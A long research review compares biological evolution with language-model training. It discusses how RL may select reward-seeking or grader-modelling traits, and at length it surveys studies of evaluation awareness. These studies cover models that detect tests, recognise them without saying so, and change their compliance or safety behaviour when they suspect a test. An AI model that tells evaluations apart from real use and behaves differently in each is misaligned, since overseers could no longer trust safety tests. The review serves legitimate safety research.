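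Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) takes a more formal approach. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses the training pressures that make a trait more or less common as measurable quantities. The team checked it against several RL pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking, which agrees with *Physics of RL*. However, a decomposition can accurately account for the changes in a run without establishing that variety caused them. To show that, researchers would have to vary the number of environments and keep everything else the same.

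### Where the parallel breaks down

A larger brain uses more of an animal's energy, but a network usually keeps the same number of weights throughout training, and producing a word takes about the same amount of arithmetic whether or not those weights encode a theory of the grader. A new ability can still displace an old one because they share the weights, so Dridi and Lehmann's limited memory slots are a better guide to training than the energy demands of brain tissue. Longer reasoning does use more computation, but the developer pays for it.

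Variation also arises differently. Mutations occur regardless of whether they help, and selection then keeps the few that do. In pretraining, the program calculates which way to move every weight to reduce the error. For a network with a million weights, a small step in a random direction typically changes the error about a thousandth as much as an equally long step in the calculated direction, and half of random steps increase the error. Most networks now have billions of weights, which makes the difference even larger.

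RL is a little closer to evolution, because the model has to produce a good answer before training can reinforce it. But the answers come from a model that has already learned a lot about what tends to work. And the calculated direction of each update only accounts for small changes, so it doesn't guarantee a path to an ability that becomes useful only once most of its parts are in place.

Human text gives training another large advantage over evolution. Evolution had no examples of thinking to copy, whereas pretraining uses text in which people explain, plan, correct themselves and discuss how examiners think. Suppose this text raises the starting share of a useful way of thinking from one answer in a million to one in a hundred. Under the policy-gradient equation, the time needed for that share to reach 50% falls by a factor of about 9,000. Similarly, the guppies' brains grew quickly because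 selection could use genetic variants that the fish already carried. Fast change during RL may also be better evidence of what pretraining supplied than of how easily RL can create something new.

These differences mostly make complex abilities easier to reach in training than in nature. An ability's being rare among animals is therefore weak evidence that it will be rare among trained models, especially if it is rare in animals because it uses a lot of energy.

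Finally, developers choose the tasks and the rewards, so RL is more like selective breeding, as on Belyaev's fox farm, than natural selection. If developers notice that an unwanted trait is spreading, they can subtract a penalty for it from the reward, as Soubki and colleagues suggest, or go back to an earlier version of the model. They can also penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. In the equations of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, this penalty limits the rise in a strategy's log-odds to the reward term divided by the penalty's strength. If the reward term is 1 and the penalty's strength is 0.5, the log-odds can rise by at most 2, so a strategy that starts at 1% never gets beyond about 7%. Nothing in nature holds a species near its ancestors in this way. But developers can only penalise a trait they know how to measure, and they may not have thought to look for a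 hitchhiking trait.

### Is learning within a lifetime a better comparison?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects a more specific use of the evolutionary analogy. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods for keeping it safe stop working. People who expect one often point out that human abilities increased greatly in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Pope argues that the reason for this increase doesn't apply to AI training.

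Pope calculates that a human brain making only two learning updates per second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, so the next generation gained almost nothing from it. Then humans began to pass knowledge on through culture. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. On this account, human brains had been improving gradually, and culture removed the bottleneck on passing learning to the next generation.

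AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove. They put most of their computation into one large model, whose weights keep what it learns, rather than training millions of small models, deleting them all and keeping a slight adjustment to the starting design. That makes a training run more like a single animal's lifetime of learning than like the evolution of a species. Pope does think that AI progress could speed up sharply, for example if AI systems did much of the research, but argues that evolution is no guide to how that would go. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* points out that, on Pope's argument, the human case supports neither side's forecast.

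Pope's explanation of why human progress was so abrupt is persuasive, and it fits the cultural brain models, in which knowledge builds up once copying is accurate enough. But it is out of date in one respect, because reasoning models now do a lot of work between updates, testing approaches, detecting mistakes and building on partial results. Most of that work is lost when the answer ends. In the *DeepSeek-R1* run, a single step could draw on nearly 17 million tokens of answers. This is still far from a billion updates for each lasting one, and every answer can contribute to the change in the weights. But a system that could save what it worked out and reuse it on later tasks would gain something like what culture gave humans.

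A more basic reply is that Pope's argument is about the speed of progress, not about which traits spread. The Price equation applies to a brain's learning as well as to a species' evolution, since traits correlated with success can become more common in both. Lifetime learning is the better comparison for how a network stores knowledge and how quickly it improves. It is less useful for explaining why a learner has a flexible mind, because an animal begins life with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Pretraining and RL start from random weights and human text, so they have to do some of what evolution does and some of what lifetime learning does.

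## Which training environments produce general ability?

In the toy models, training favours habits that help with many tasks, but the models assume that these habits already exist. In his 2020 post *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Richard Ngo asked how often training would lead to general intelligence. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system with roughly human-like general intelligence.) He distinguishes how much general intelligence would help in a given training environment from whether training's small adjustments would lead to it.

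The easy paths hypothesis is that many environments are favourable in both respects. The hard paths hypothesis is that few are, and that most training runs get stuck with a set of specialised skills.

### The case for hard paths

Ngo's main examples are chess, Go and the computer game StarCraft. Each once seemed to test broad intelligence, but researchers built very strong players of each game that were useless at anything else. Ngo argues that this happened because networks learn the skills their feedback rewards. A chess program's score doesn't depend on whether it can also plan a trip, so training on that score doesn't favor programs that can.

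Humans evolved general intelligence in an environment that nobody designed to produce it, but Ngo argues that this doesn't show how likely such an environment is to do so, because only creatures whose environment did produce general intelligence can ask the question. Our ancestors' bodies and surroundings also had many features that may have helped: large groups, cooked meat, hunting together, sexual selection, long childhoods, teaching, the need to catch rule-breakers, nimble fingers, a flexible voice and sharp senses. If general intelligence needed most of these at once, the designers of training environments would have a lot to reproduce. Comparisons between species support some of these features better than others. For instance, vertebrates with large brains tend to develop slowly, but they don't reliably live in large groups.

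Ngo also proposes a thought experiment. Suppose an animal species suddenly had as many neurons as humans do, with no extra weight or energy use, and its brain then kept evolving for about 100 million years while its body stayed the same. The experiment sets aside whether a large brain is worth its energy. Ngo expects that nearly every species would get better at what it already does, and that most would never manage advanced mathematics or science. Some are too solitary for language to be useful. Others have no limbs that could use complex tools, or would soon dominate their surroundings so thoroughly that more intelligence would help them little.

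Nobody can run this experiment, so it describes Ngo's expectations more than it tests them. But it shows why abundant computation might not be enough to produce general ability. A developer who gives a network more weights is like the experimenter who supplies extra neurons, and the network still needs an environment that makes good use of them.

### Two replies, and what language models have done since

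In the comments on Ngo's post, the writer Gwern Branwen objected that researchers weren't short of environments. A lack of good simulators had never kept them from solving Go. The best general game-playing programs still failed at several old Atari games, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, hadn't been trained on all of its text even once. Gwern doubted that the field would ever have so much computing power that its main problem was thinking up tasks. Ngo conceded that the claim was weak for 2020 but said it was mostly about the coming decades. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future.

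Another objection, from the researcher Steven Byrnes, is that evolution may have taken so long because of chicken-and-egg problems that an AI system trained on human text doesn't have. Language is useful only to an animal whose companions already speak and listen, and the skills needed to run a technological society bring little benefit before that society exists. Byrnes thought that the transformer architecture held GPT-3 back, and that a better architecture could become generally intelligent when trained on the same text. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that environments mattered less than the post had suggested, but suspected that text prediction alone would level off before it produced much reasoning.

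Byrnes was right about text but has so far been wrong about the architecture, since the models that learned to reason are still transformers. The *DeepSeek-R1* run changed the environment by adding problems with checkable answers after pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a version of the company's next main model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The model also reached gold-medal level in an international programming olympiad without training aimed at that contest. So Ngo was right that text prediction needed a supplement, though the supplement turned out to be fairly simple.

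Gwern's point was accurate in 2020 but is much less so now. *SPADE* (2026) reports a growing consensus that the next advances in RL for agents will come from more environments rather than better algorithms. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls tasks the "fundamental fuel for agent learning" and notes that good ones used to take a lot of manual work. Language models now do much of that work. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a pipeline built on GPT-5 produced 1,000 working software environments, each with its own database and tools, for about $57 per hundred.

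Language models therefore followed a fairly easy path to general ability, but this isn't strong evidence that many environments offer one, because the models learned from text written by a species that was already generally intelligent. The easy paths hypothesis could still be false for environments without such text, which are the ones relevant to evolution. That may matter little for AI development, since developers need only one path that works.

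### Candidate features and their counterparts in nature

Several features of training might make it easier for agents to develop general ability. Each resembles a selection pressure on animals, and in some cases training on human text partly replaces that pressure.

| Feature of training | Nearest pressure on animals | What human text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of task | More problems than innate responses can cover | Covers most subjects before RL begins |
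| A new problem in each episode | A world that changes between generations but not within one | Gives some practice, since a reader must pick up new names and patterns |
| Rivals that improve | Competition for food, mates and status | Describes tactics and motives, so a model need not rediscover them |
| Long tasks | Distant food and skills that pay off late | Supplies enough skill for a first success |
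| Imitation | Young animals copying skilled adults | Replaces most of the slow build-up of culture |

### Many kinds of task

In 2021 DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world where a program could generate an enormous number of games, such as putting one object next to another or keeping it away from an opponent. After playing about 700,000 different games, the agents made at least some progress in nearly all of a set of games they hadn't seen, but their abilities did not extend beyond XLand. In the new games, they often experimented until something worked.

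With language models, the usual test is to train in many small software environments and then measure success in others. In *Agent-World* (2026), a system built databases and tools on many themes, with tasks that a program could check, and then trained a small open model in up to 1,978 of these environments. The model's average score on four tests, including web search and airline customer service, rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. Each added environment helped less after about 500. Variety may not explain the whole gain, because the model also learned to imitate 40,000 solutions from a stronger model before RL began.

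*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of variety. A model trained on 20,000 artificial programming problems of four kinds did better on mathematics tests than the same model trained on 25,000 real contest problems. The varied set was smaller, so quantity can't be the reason, but artificial and real problems also differ in ways other than variety.

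Developers report conflicting results on whether RL on a narrow range of tasks improves performance on others. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, RL in automatically built environments, with tasks such as planning a trip on a budget, raised scores on three tests of tool use, while RL on programming and web search alone did not. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale RL on software repair that also improved performance on mathematics, general reasoning and other agent tasks. The models, tests and amount of training all differed, so both results could be correct.

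Narrow RL can also make models worse at other tasks. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models in one text environment at a time and tested them in others. The four environments were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In one set of runs, household training raised success in the household from 21.9% to 82.5% but lowered it in the laboratory from 18.0% to 10.0% and in Sokoban from 14.1% to 9.8%. These losses resemble the overwriting of memory slots in Dridi and Lehmann's model of animal learning.

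More realistic training environments didn't lead to better transfer. After training on Sokoban, success on laboratory tasks was 13.0%, higher than after training on household tasks, even though household tasks have far more in common with laboratory tasks. Liu and colleagues suspected that training does less damage to performance in other environments when there is more information to sort through, so they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to about half of the training episodes. For models trained in the shop, this raised success in the other environments by about a third. This may be because a model that has to pick out what matters can't rely as much on the fixed wording of one environment.

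*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks under the same rules from adding environments with different rules. Agents trained in a few fixed environments often fail when the rules change, so a thousand new shopping requests may improve general ability less than ten new kinds of software. But in *Agent World Model*, training in only 10 environments made a model worse, while training in 100 or 526 made it better. On a test of calling software functions, success rose by 26.7 percentage points on the simplest tasks but by only 1.1 points on the hardest.

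*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* proposes that these mixed results arise because RL strengthens strategies that work on the training problems, and the change spreads to other problems that the network represents in a similar way. The model improves on those other problems if the same strategies work there, and gets worse if they need a strategy that training has weakened. The effect also depends on the model's starting tendencies. After RL on the same mathematics problems, a Qwen model from Alibaba and a Gemma model from Google moved in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics.

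The Qwen model also used fewer strategies per question after training, 2.66 on average compared with 3.24 before. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the original model's 16 answers to that question. These strategies weren't necessarily new, since a sample of 16 can easily miss a rare one. On a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On many mathematics tests, the share of problems solved at least once fell, so RL sometimes widens and sometimes narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

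### A new problem in every episode

A model can do well on many tasks without learning within an episode if training has stored a response to each kind of task in its weights. It must learn within the episode when each episode contains something that training could not have stored in advance.

Suppose an agent gets 10 tries per episode at a machine with four levers, only one of which gives a reward. The rewarded lever is chosen at random for each episode and stays the same throughout it. Always pulling the same lever scores 2.5 on average, while trying the levers in turn and then repeating the one that works scores 8.5. This is Stephens's condition for the evolution of learning, with an episode in place of a lifetime.

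DeepMind used this principle in 2023 to train its adaptive agent in a new version of XLand. The agent got several tries at each task and could remember its earlier attempts. It often had to discover hidden rules, such as which objects combined to make a new one. After training on a vast range of tasks, it could work out unfamiliar ones about as quickly as human players, without further changes to its weights.

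*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies the same situation mathematically. An agent that isn't told its task, and has to infer it from what it has seen and done so far, must keep the information it needs about its world in memory. It can't rely on fixed habits alone, however well trained they are.

### Rivals that keep improving

When an agent's opponents also learn, its environment gets harder without anyone redesigning it. In 2019 OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a reward when no seeker could see them, and seekers earned one when they could see a hider. The seekers first learned to chase. The hiders then learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the search began. This sequence took hundreds of millions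 of games, and the agents were never directly rewarded for using tools.

An arms race of this kind makes new skills easier to reach, because each one has to beat only the opponent's latest skill. But when OpenAI retrained the hide-and-seek agents on other tasks, such as counting objects and building from a plan, their earlier training helped modestly on some and not at all on others. Chess and Go programs that train against themselves also remain specialists. Competition seems to increase ability at whatever the contest covers. Primates compete for food, mates and allies, so their rivals pose a wider range of problems than a board game opponent does.

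Developers can also raise the difficulty steadily without an opponent. In *Agent-World*, a second model examined the trained model's failures and wrote new tasks aimed at its weaknesses. Two rounds raised the trained model's score on database tasks from 29.5% to 38.1%, though some of the gain may come simply from more training. *SPADE* describes a system that trains a problem-writer alongside a problem-solver and rewards the writer for problems at the edge of the solver's ability. If such methods work as well as opponents do, competition may help mainly by keeping the difficulty matched to the model's ability.

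### Long tasks

Long tasks favour planning, because an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Liu and colleagues found that training in Sokoban and the laboratory, which had the longest attempts, did the least damage to skills in other environments. But the evidence on length is weak, because the household did the most damage in the main comparison and its attempts were almost as long. Attempts averaged 44.0 steps in Sokoban, 43.5 in the laboratory and 42.0 in the household. The shop averaged only 33.9 steps and did slightly less damage than the household.

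Success is also rarer on longer tasks. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 10-step task on about 35% of attempts but a 50-step task on only 0.5%. In a group of 16 attempts at the longer task, the chance of even one success is about 8%, so most groups contain no successful attempt for RL to reinforce. In *Agent World Model*, each of the three models failed every attempt at roughly a quarter of the training tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* kept only the tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts.

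Many training tasks give a reward only at the end, while a foraging animal usually finds some food along the way. Developers can narrow this difference by rewarding partial success. In *Agent World Model*, a partly completed task earned a tenth of the full reward.

### With and without human examples

Human text and demonstrations make the biggest difference to what RL can achieve. In Liu and colleagues' laboratory environment, the original model almost never succeeded, even after extensive RL. Training it to imitate expert solutions raised its success rate to 18.0%, and RL then added another 20.2 percentage points. But imitation also made skills that the examples didn't cover easier to lose. After later training in the shop environment, a model's success rate in Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.0% if it had gone through the imitation stage, but stayed at about 12.5% if it hadn't.

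Video game agents have followed the same course. *SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that early agents trained from scratch mostly failed outside their training environments. The SIMA 2 agent starts from a Gemini language model and then learns mostly from recordings of human players. It can carry out instructions in games it never trained on, including a Viking survival game from 2024. The developers had to mix Gemini's ordinary training data with the recordings to keep the agent from losing its ability to reason and converse.

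In the cultural brain models, a population has to get through a period when nobody knows much worth copying. A language model skips that period because it learns from what people have already written. It also gets much of the benefit of teaching, a long childhood and a flexible voice from the writing of people who had them, so its training doesn't need to supply several of the helpful conditions on Ngo's list. Text is a poorer substitute for nimble fingers, because it describes manual work without providing practice at it.

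A project at Harvard's Kempner Institute gives some idea of how a population develops without human examples. Joseph Bejjani, Aaron Walsman and their colleagues simulated grid worlds containing food, water and hazards (John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*). A small neural network controlled each creature, and the larger worlds held tens of thousands of creatures. The researchers set no goal and gave no reward. Creatures that gathered more resources reproduced more, and random mutations changed their offspring's networks.

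When food lay far from water, creatures with better senses, such as an internal compass, reliably evolved to travel long distances between the two. In small worlds, useful behaviour sometimes appeared and then vanished because of early accidents or harmful mutations, while larger populations could recover. So the same pressure can produce different results depending on what the creatures can perceive and how many of them there are, which supports Ngo's inclusion of sharp senses. But long-distance foraging is far from general intelligence, and the simulation was tiny compared with natural evolution, so it can't show that a longer evolutionary path is hard. Walsman says that nobody yet knows whether a virtual octopus would need a huge world or just a well-designed one.

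### What a competent agent must know about its world

Other researchers have studied what an agent must know to do well in many situations, regardless of how it was trained. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that makes a decision from partial information. Someone then changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed. For example, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain drug. The agent's regret is how much worse its decisions are, on average, than the best possible ones.

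Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent's regret stays low across a large enough set of changes to its environment, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate map of what causes what. The map is exact when regret is zero, and for small regret its errors grow in proportion. The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment, that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and that the agent performs well under changes to every relevant variable. It also excludes some finely balanced environments in which a cause has no effect on the best decision.

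Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that act over many steps. They assume that:

- the world has a finite number of states, and an agent can get from any of them to any other;
- its rules never change;
- the agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions to choose from, and never acts at random;
- for every goal made up of at most *n* smaller goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

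Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let *P̂* be the estimate that an observer can work out from the agent's choices. Then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability *P*. Before pressing it 50 times, the agent chooses whether to aim for the door opening at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A competent agent chooses the likelier outcome, so the value of *k* at which it switches, divided by 50, gives an estimate of *P*. For example, if it chooses "more than" when *k* is 20 and "at most" when *k* is 30, the door must open about half the time.

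Fifty presses correspond to a goal with about 101 parts. If *P* is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible, so that *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. With only 11 parts, the error limit is about 0.24. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore encode a more accurate model. The model can still miss rare events. If the door opens 1% of the time, the limit with 101 parts is about 0.015, so an agent could meet the standard with a model in which the door never opens.

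Later work relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes act at random and see only part of their world, and reduces the number of goals they have to handle. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only good average performance across a set of tests, which is closer to how people judge real systems.

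These theorems don't apply to agents with narrow tasks. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at bringing about immediate outcomes even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities involved. It needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. A chess program may need a good model of chess, but no theorem shows that it must model anything outside the game.

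The theorems also don't show that training will find a competent agent, only what such an agent must encode if it exists. Richens and Everitt make this point and add that some training data doesn't contain enough information to reveal the causes at work. An agent can also encode a model without using it. An observer can recover the model from the agent's choices even if the agent never consults anything like it when planning.

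For the same reason, Richens and colleagues go too far when they suggest that simple navigation tasks, which an animal has to get right the first time, could explain abilities that other theories attribute to social life or unpredictable food. The theorem does imply that an animal that succeeds at enough of these tasks must have a model of its surroundings. But it doesn't explain why some lineages came to solve so many long problems when most animals get by without doing so, which is what the social and ecological theories are meant to explain.

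There is some direct evidence that learning to model one environment carries over to others. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used RL to train a language model to predict how a computer terminal would respond to commands. Within 100 steps, its score rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores for predicting software engineering, web search and tool-calling environments, which this RL didn't include, rose by 11.5, 11.8 and 5.0 points. These scores measure prediction, not task completion, but they suggest that the model learned something general about how software reacts.

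How much of the world an agent has to model depends on what its tasks test. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent a distinction that never affects its success. For example, an agent whose results never depend on who grades it could satisfy all of these theorems without representing a grader.

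## How does a trained model come to know its own situation?

Pretraining can lead language models to represent graders before RL begins, because some of the text they learn to predict is about graders, tests and other language models. A model therefore learns a lot about systems like itself, but it can predict this text without applying any of it to itself.

A model can learn facts about itself, such as that it is a language model and that companies test language models before release. It can recognise its present circumstances, for example that the current conversation is a test. It can also say that it has recognised this, and it can act on that recognition, perhaps by refusing a request it would otherwise have granted. Researchers call the recognition of tests evaluation awareness. Much of the disagreement about it comes from measuring one of these four things and drawing conclusions about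 another.

### What pretraining supplies

Suppose a paper in the training data contains the phrase "the model suspected that it was being evaluated". A network that has learned nothing about AI research might give the last word a probability of 5%, for an error of about 3.00, while one that has learned how researchers test models might give it 40%, for an error of about 0.92. Training strengthens the representations that reduce this error, as it does for facts about other subjects, such as wolves. Other documents explain how developers reward and monitor models.

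No animal evolved with access to a written account of its own selection. The guppies in the brain-size experiments could not have learned that researchers would weigh their brains. Even humans have had a theory of natural selection for less than two centuries, which is far too short a time for it to have shaped our brains.

A model can know about language models without knowing that it is one. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) illustrates this with an imagined case in which the actor Brad Pitt has lost his memory. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine, but he doesn't look for it until he realises that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could know exactly how companies test language models and make no use of that knowledge.

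Berglund and colleagues speculate that pretraining could close this gap in two ways. First, knowing what it is might help a model predict its own training data. Suppose the data includes a paper explaining that the developers removed any document that shared 2,000 consecutive tokens with another. If a document has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, the next token must be different. A model could infer this from the paper only if it connected the paper with the text it was predicting. But it might learn the same pattern from examples first, and then making the connection wouldn't improve its predictions.

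Second, a model might infer that it is a language model because that best explains the text it encounters. This text comes mostly from American websites of the 2020s, a tiny and peculiar sample of everything people have written. Fine-tuning, a later stage of training on smaller and more selective data, can teach the model about its situation more directly, because developers can reward accurate statements it makes about itself.

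Measurements at different stages of training fit this division of labour. Heidari and colleagues found that Olmo 3 models had an internal signal separating test questions from ordinary chat after pretraining alone. The signal became clearer when the developers fine-tuned the models on example answers, and its direction hardly changed after that. The smaller model showed some sign of recognising a test in 0.5% of its answers before fine-tuning and 3.7% afterwards. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* and found that training to follow instructions improved test detection more than a tenfold increase in size did.

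### Early tests

Berglund and colleagues also tested whether a model can use facts from training without a reminder. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The fine-tuning data included no examples of these chatbots' replies. The researchers then asked in English how Pangolin would answer a question, and counted an answer in German as correct. The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

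Fine-tuning GPT-3 on 300 copies of one description hardly helped. It scored at most 6% across the seven chatbots, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. With 300 paraphrases, it scored 17%, and larger models generally did better. The task was harder when a model had to combine two documents, one naming the company that made the chatbot and the other describing what the chatbot does, and the best score was 9%. Real pretraining text is more like the paraphrases than the copies, since many people describe the same tests in different words.

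Another of their experiments shows that such knowledge can let RL select for a behaviour it would otherwise miss. A small model earned up to 1 point for a positive film review and 10 more for writing in German. The prompt asked how Pangolin would respond, but it was in English and didn't mention German. After 500 steps of RL, models trained on documents describing Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time, and their average reward was 9.16. Models trained on the same documents without those descriptions never found the bonus, and their average reward levelled off at 0.94.

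In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues published a much broader test, the Situational Awareness Dataset. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), it has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories and tests both question answering and instruction following. In one category, models must judge whether a short text comes from a test or from real use. Also in 2024, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3 Opus had suggested during a retrieval task, without being asked, that someone had inserted an odd sentence as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention.

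### Telling tests from real use

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes how Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which ones came from tests. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. This means that, given a random test and a random real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. On transcripts of agents using tools, the best score was 0.95.

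*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the human score in Needham's study as about 0.92, which would be higher than any model's overall score. Nayan and colleagues report 0.819, perhaps because they used only the chat transcripts.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. These scores aren't directly comparable with the human score, because the transcripts were different. They also depend on the method. For example, all the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, so a different mix of transcripts could change the ranking.

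Asking a model directly about its situation probably reveals close to the most it can recognise, but it reveals little about what the model notices unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Anyone who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

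### Why the measures disagree

In the study by Heidari and colleagues, the correlation between the internal signal and spoken awareness stayed below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them it was no stronger than for a random direction in the network's activity. But when the researchers pushed a model's activity towards the test side of the signal as it wrote, three of the four models they tried wrote more about tests. Those three models' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by up to 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points. The fourth model responded erratically.

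These results are compatible. The signal shows that the network contains information about its circumstances, but later layers may not use it. A strong artificial intervention can make the information affect those layers when it normally would not. Even a model that does use the information may not mention it while solving an arithmetic problem, since doing so would do little to help solve the problem.

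The signal may also be a poor measure of recognition. Checking this requires knowing when a model has recognised a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it takes a prompt to be a test, and not to discuss tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity, using ten signals like Heidari's and two other families of methods, but none consistently beat chance.

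The symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared on 99.7% of the questions from a general-knowledge exam but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests from a safety test, so it mostly indicates whether a prompt looks like an exam question. That should have made detection easier, so the detectors' failure is more worrying.

Several earlier studies pushed a model's internal activity towards or away from the pattern associated with being tested, and its refusals of harmful requests changed. Awareness of being tested may cause refusals, or the push might affect refusals directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual units whose activity was most distinctive when QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote about being tested. Holding 5,000 of these units at their usual values almost eliminated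 such remarks, and holding more of them reduced refusals too.

Refusals fell even on questions where the model's original answer hadn't mentioned a test. Holding 30,000 units fixed lowered the refusal rate on those questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when randomly chosen units were held fixed. Feng and colleagues estimate that losing the remarks about being tested explains only 4% to 10% of the overall fall. About half came from a direct effect on refusal, because the same units help produce both the remarks and the refusals. The rest could reflect weaker unspoken awareness or other changes inside the network.

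### Does awareness change behaviour?

Telling a model that it is being tested, while changing nothing else, is the clearest way to find out whether this information affects its behavior. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment on how much models' own values bias their answers. Adding a sentence that said the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the bias in almost every model.

Nayan and colleagues ran a similar test on 35 open models, using harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it added that the situation was real. If models behaved well because they believed they were being tested, telling them the situation was real should have made them comply more. They may instead have become more careful whenever a prompt stressed that the answer mattered.

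In this study, the models that were best at detecting tests also changed their behavior the least when the researchers framed a harmful request differently. The correlation was −0.79, and controlling for model size barely changed it. So being good at detecting tests doesn't imply that a model behaves very differently when it is tested.

The evidence is harder to interpret when a model notices a test without being told. In the simulated robot tests of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. The more obviously dangerous tasks may have prompted both the suspicion and the caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct response. It then decided that it was probably meant to pour the liquid, and poured it.

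Other experiments found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied. Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which adding or deleting remarks about being tested changed the answers of open reasoning models little or not at all, but they also cite a study in which such edits changed how often models took covert actions. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), exam-like wording made one open model reason longer about mathematics problems but did not make it consistently more accurate.

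Part of the inconsistency may arise because models can notice different things about their situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) separates noticing that an environment is simulated from noticing that its purpose is to test the model's conduct. A model that notices only the simulation may behave worse than it would in reality, because nothing it does there can hurt anyone, while a model that notices the purpose may behave better. The average effect of awareness across both kinds of case could therefore be near zero even if the effect in each were large.

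These experiments show that information about being tested can change what a model does. They don't support a standard correction to safety scores, because the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and on what it thinks the test is for.

### General capability or specific cues?

Newer models are better at spotting tests, possibly because they are better at reasoning in general. But they may also have been trained on more text about AI testing, so a trend across releases can't separate the two explanations. Most test sets can't separate them either, because tests tend to look different from real use, with multiple-choice questions, tidy wording and made-up company names.

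Small models seem to rely heavily on such cues. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. In models with around 12 billion parameters, the share was about 60%, and about another 35% involved inferring the prompt's purpose or remembering a known test. This looks like a shift towards general reasoning, but a remembered test is also a specific cue, and the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that determined its answer.

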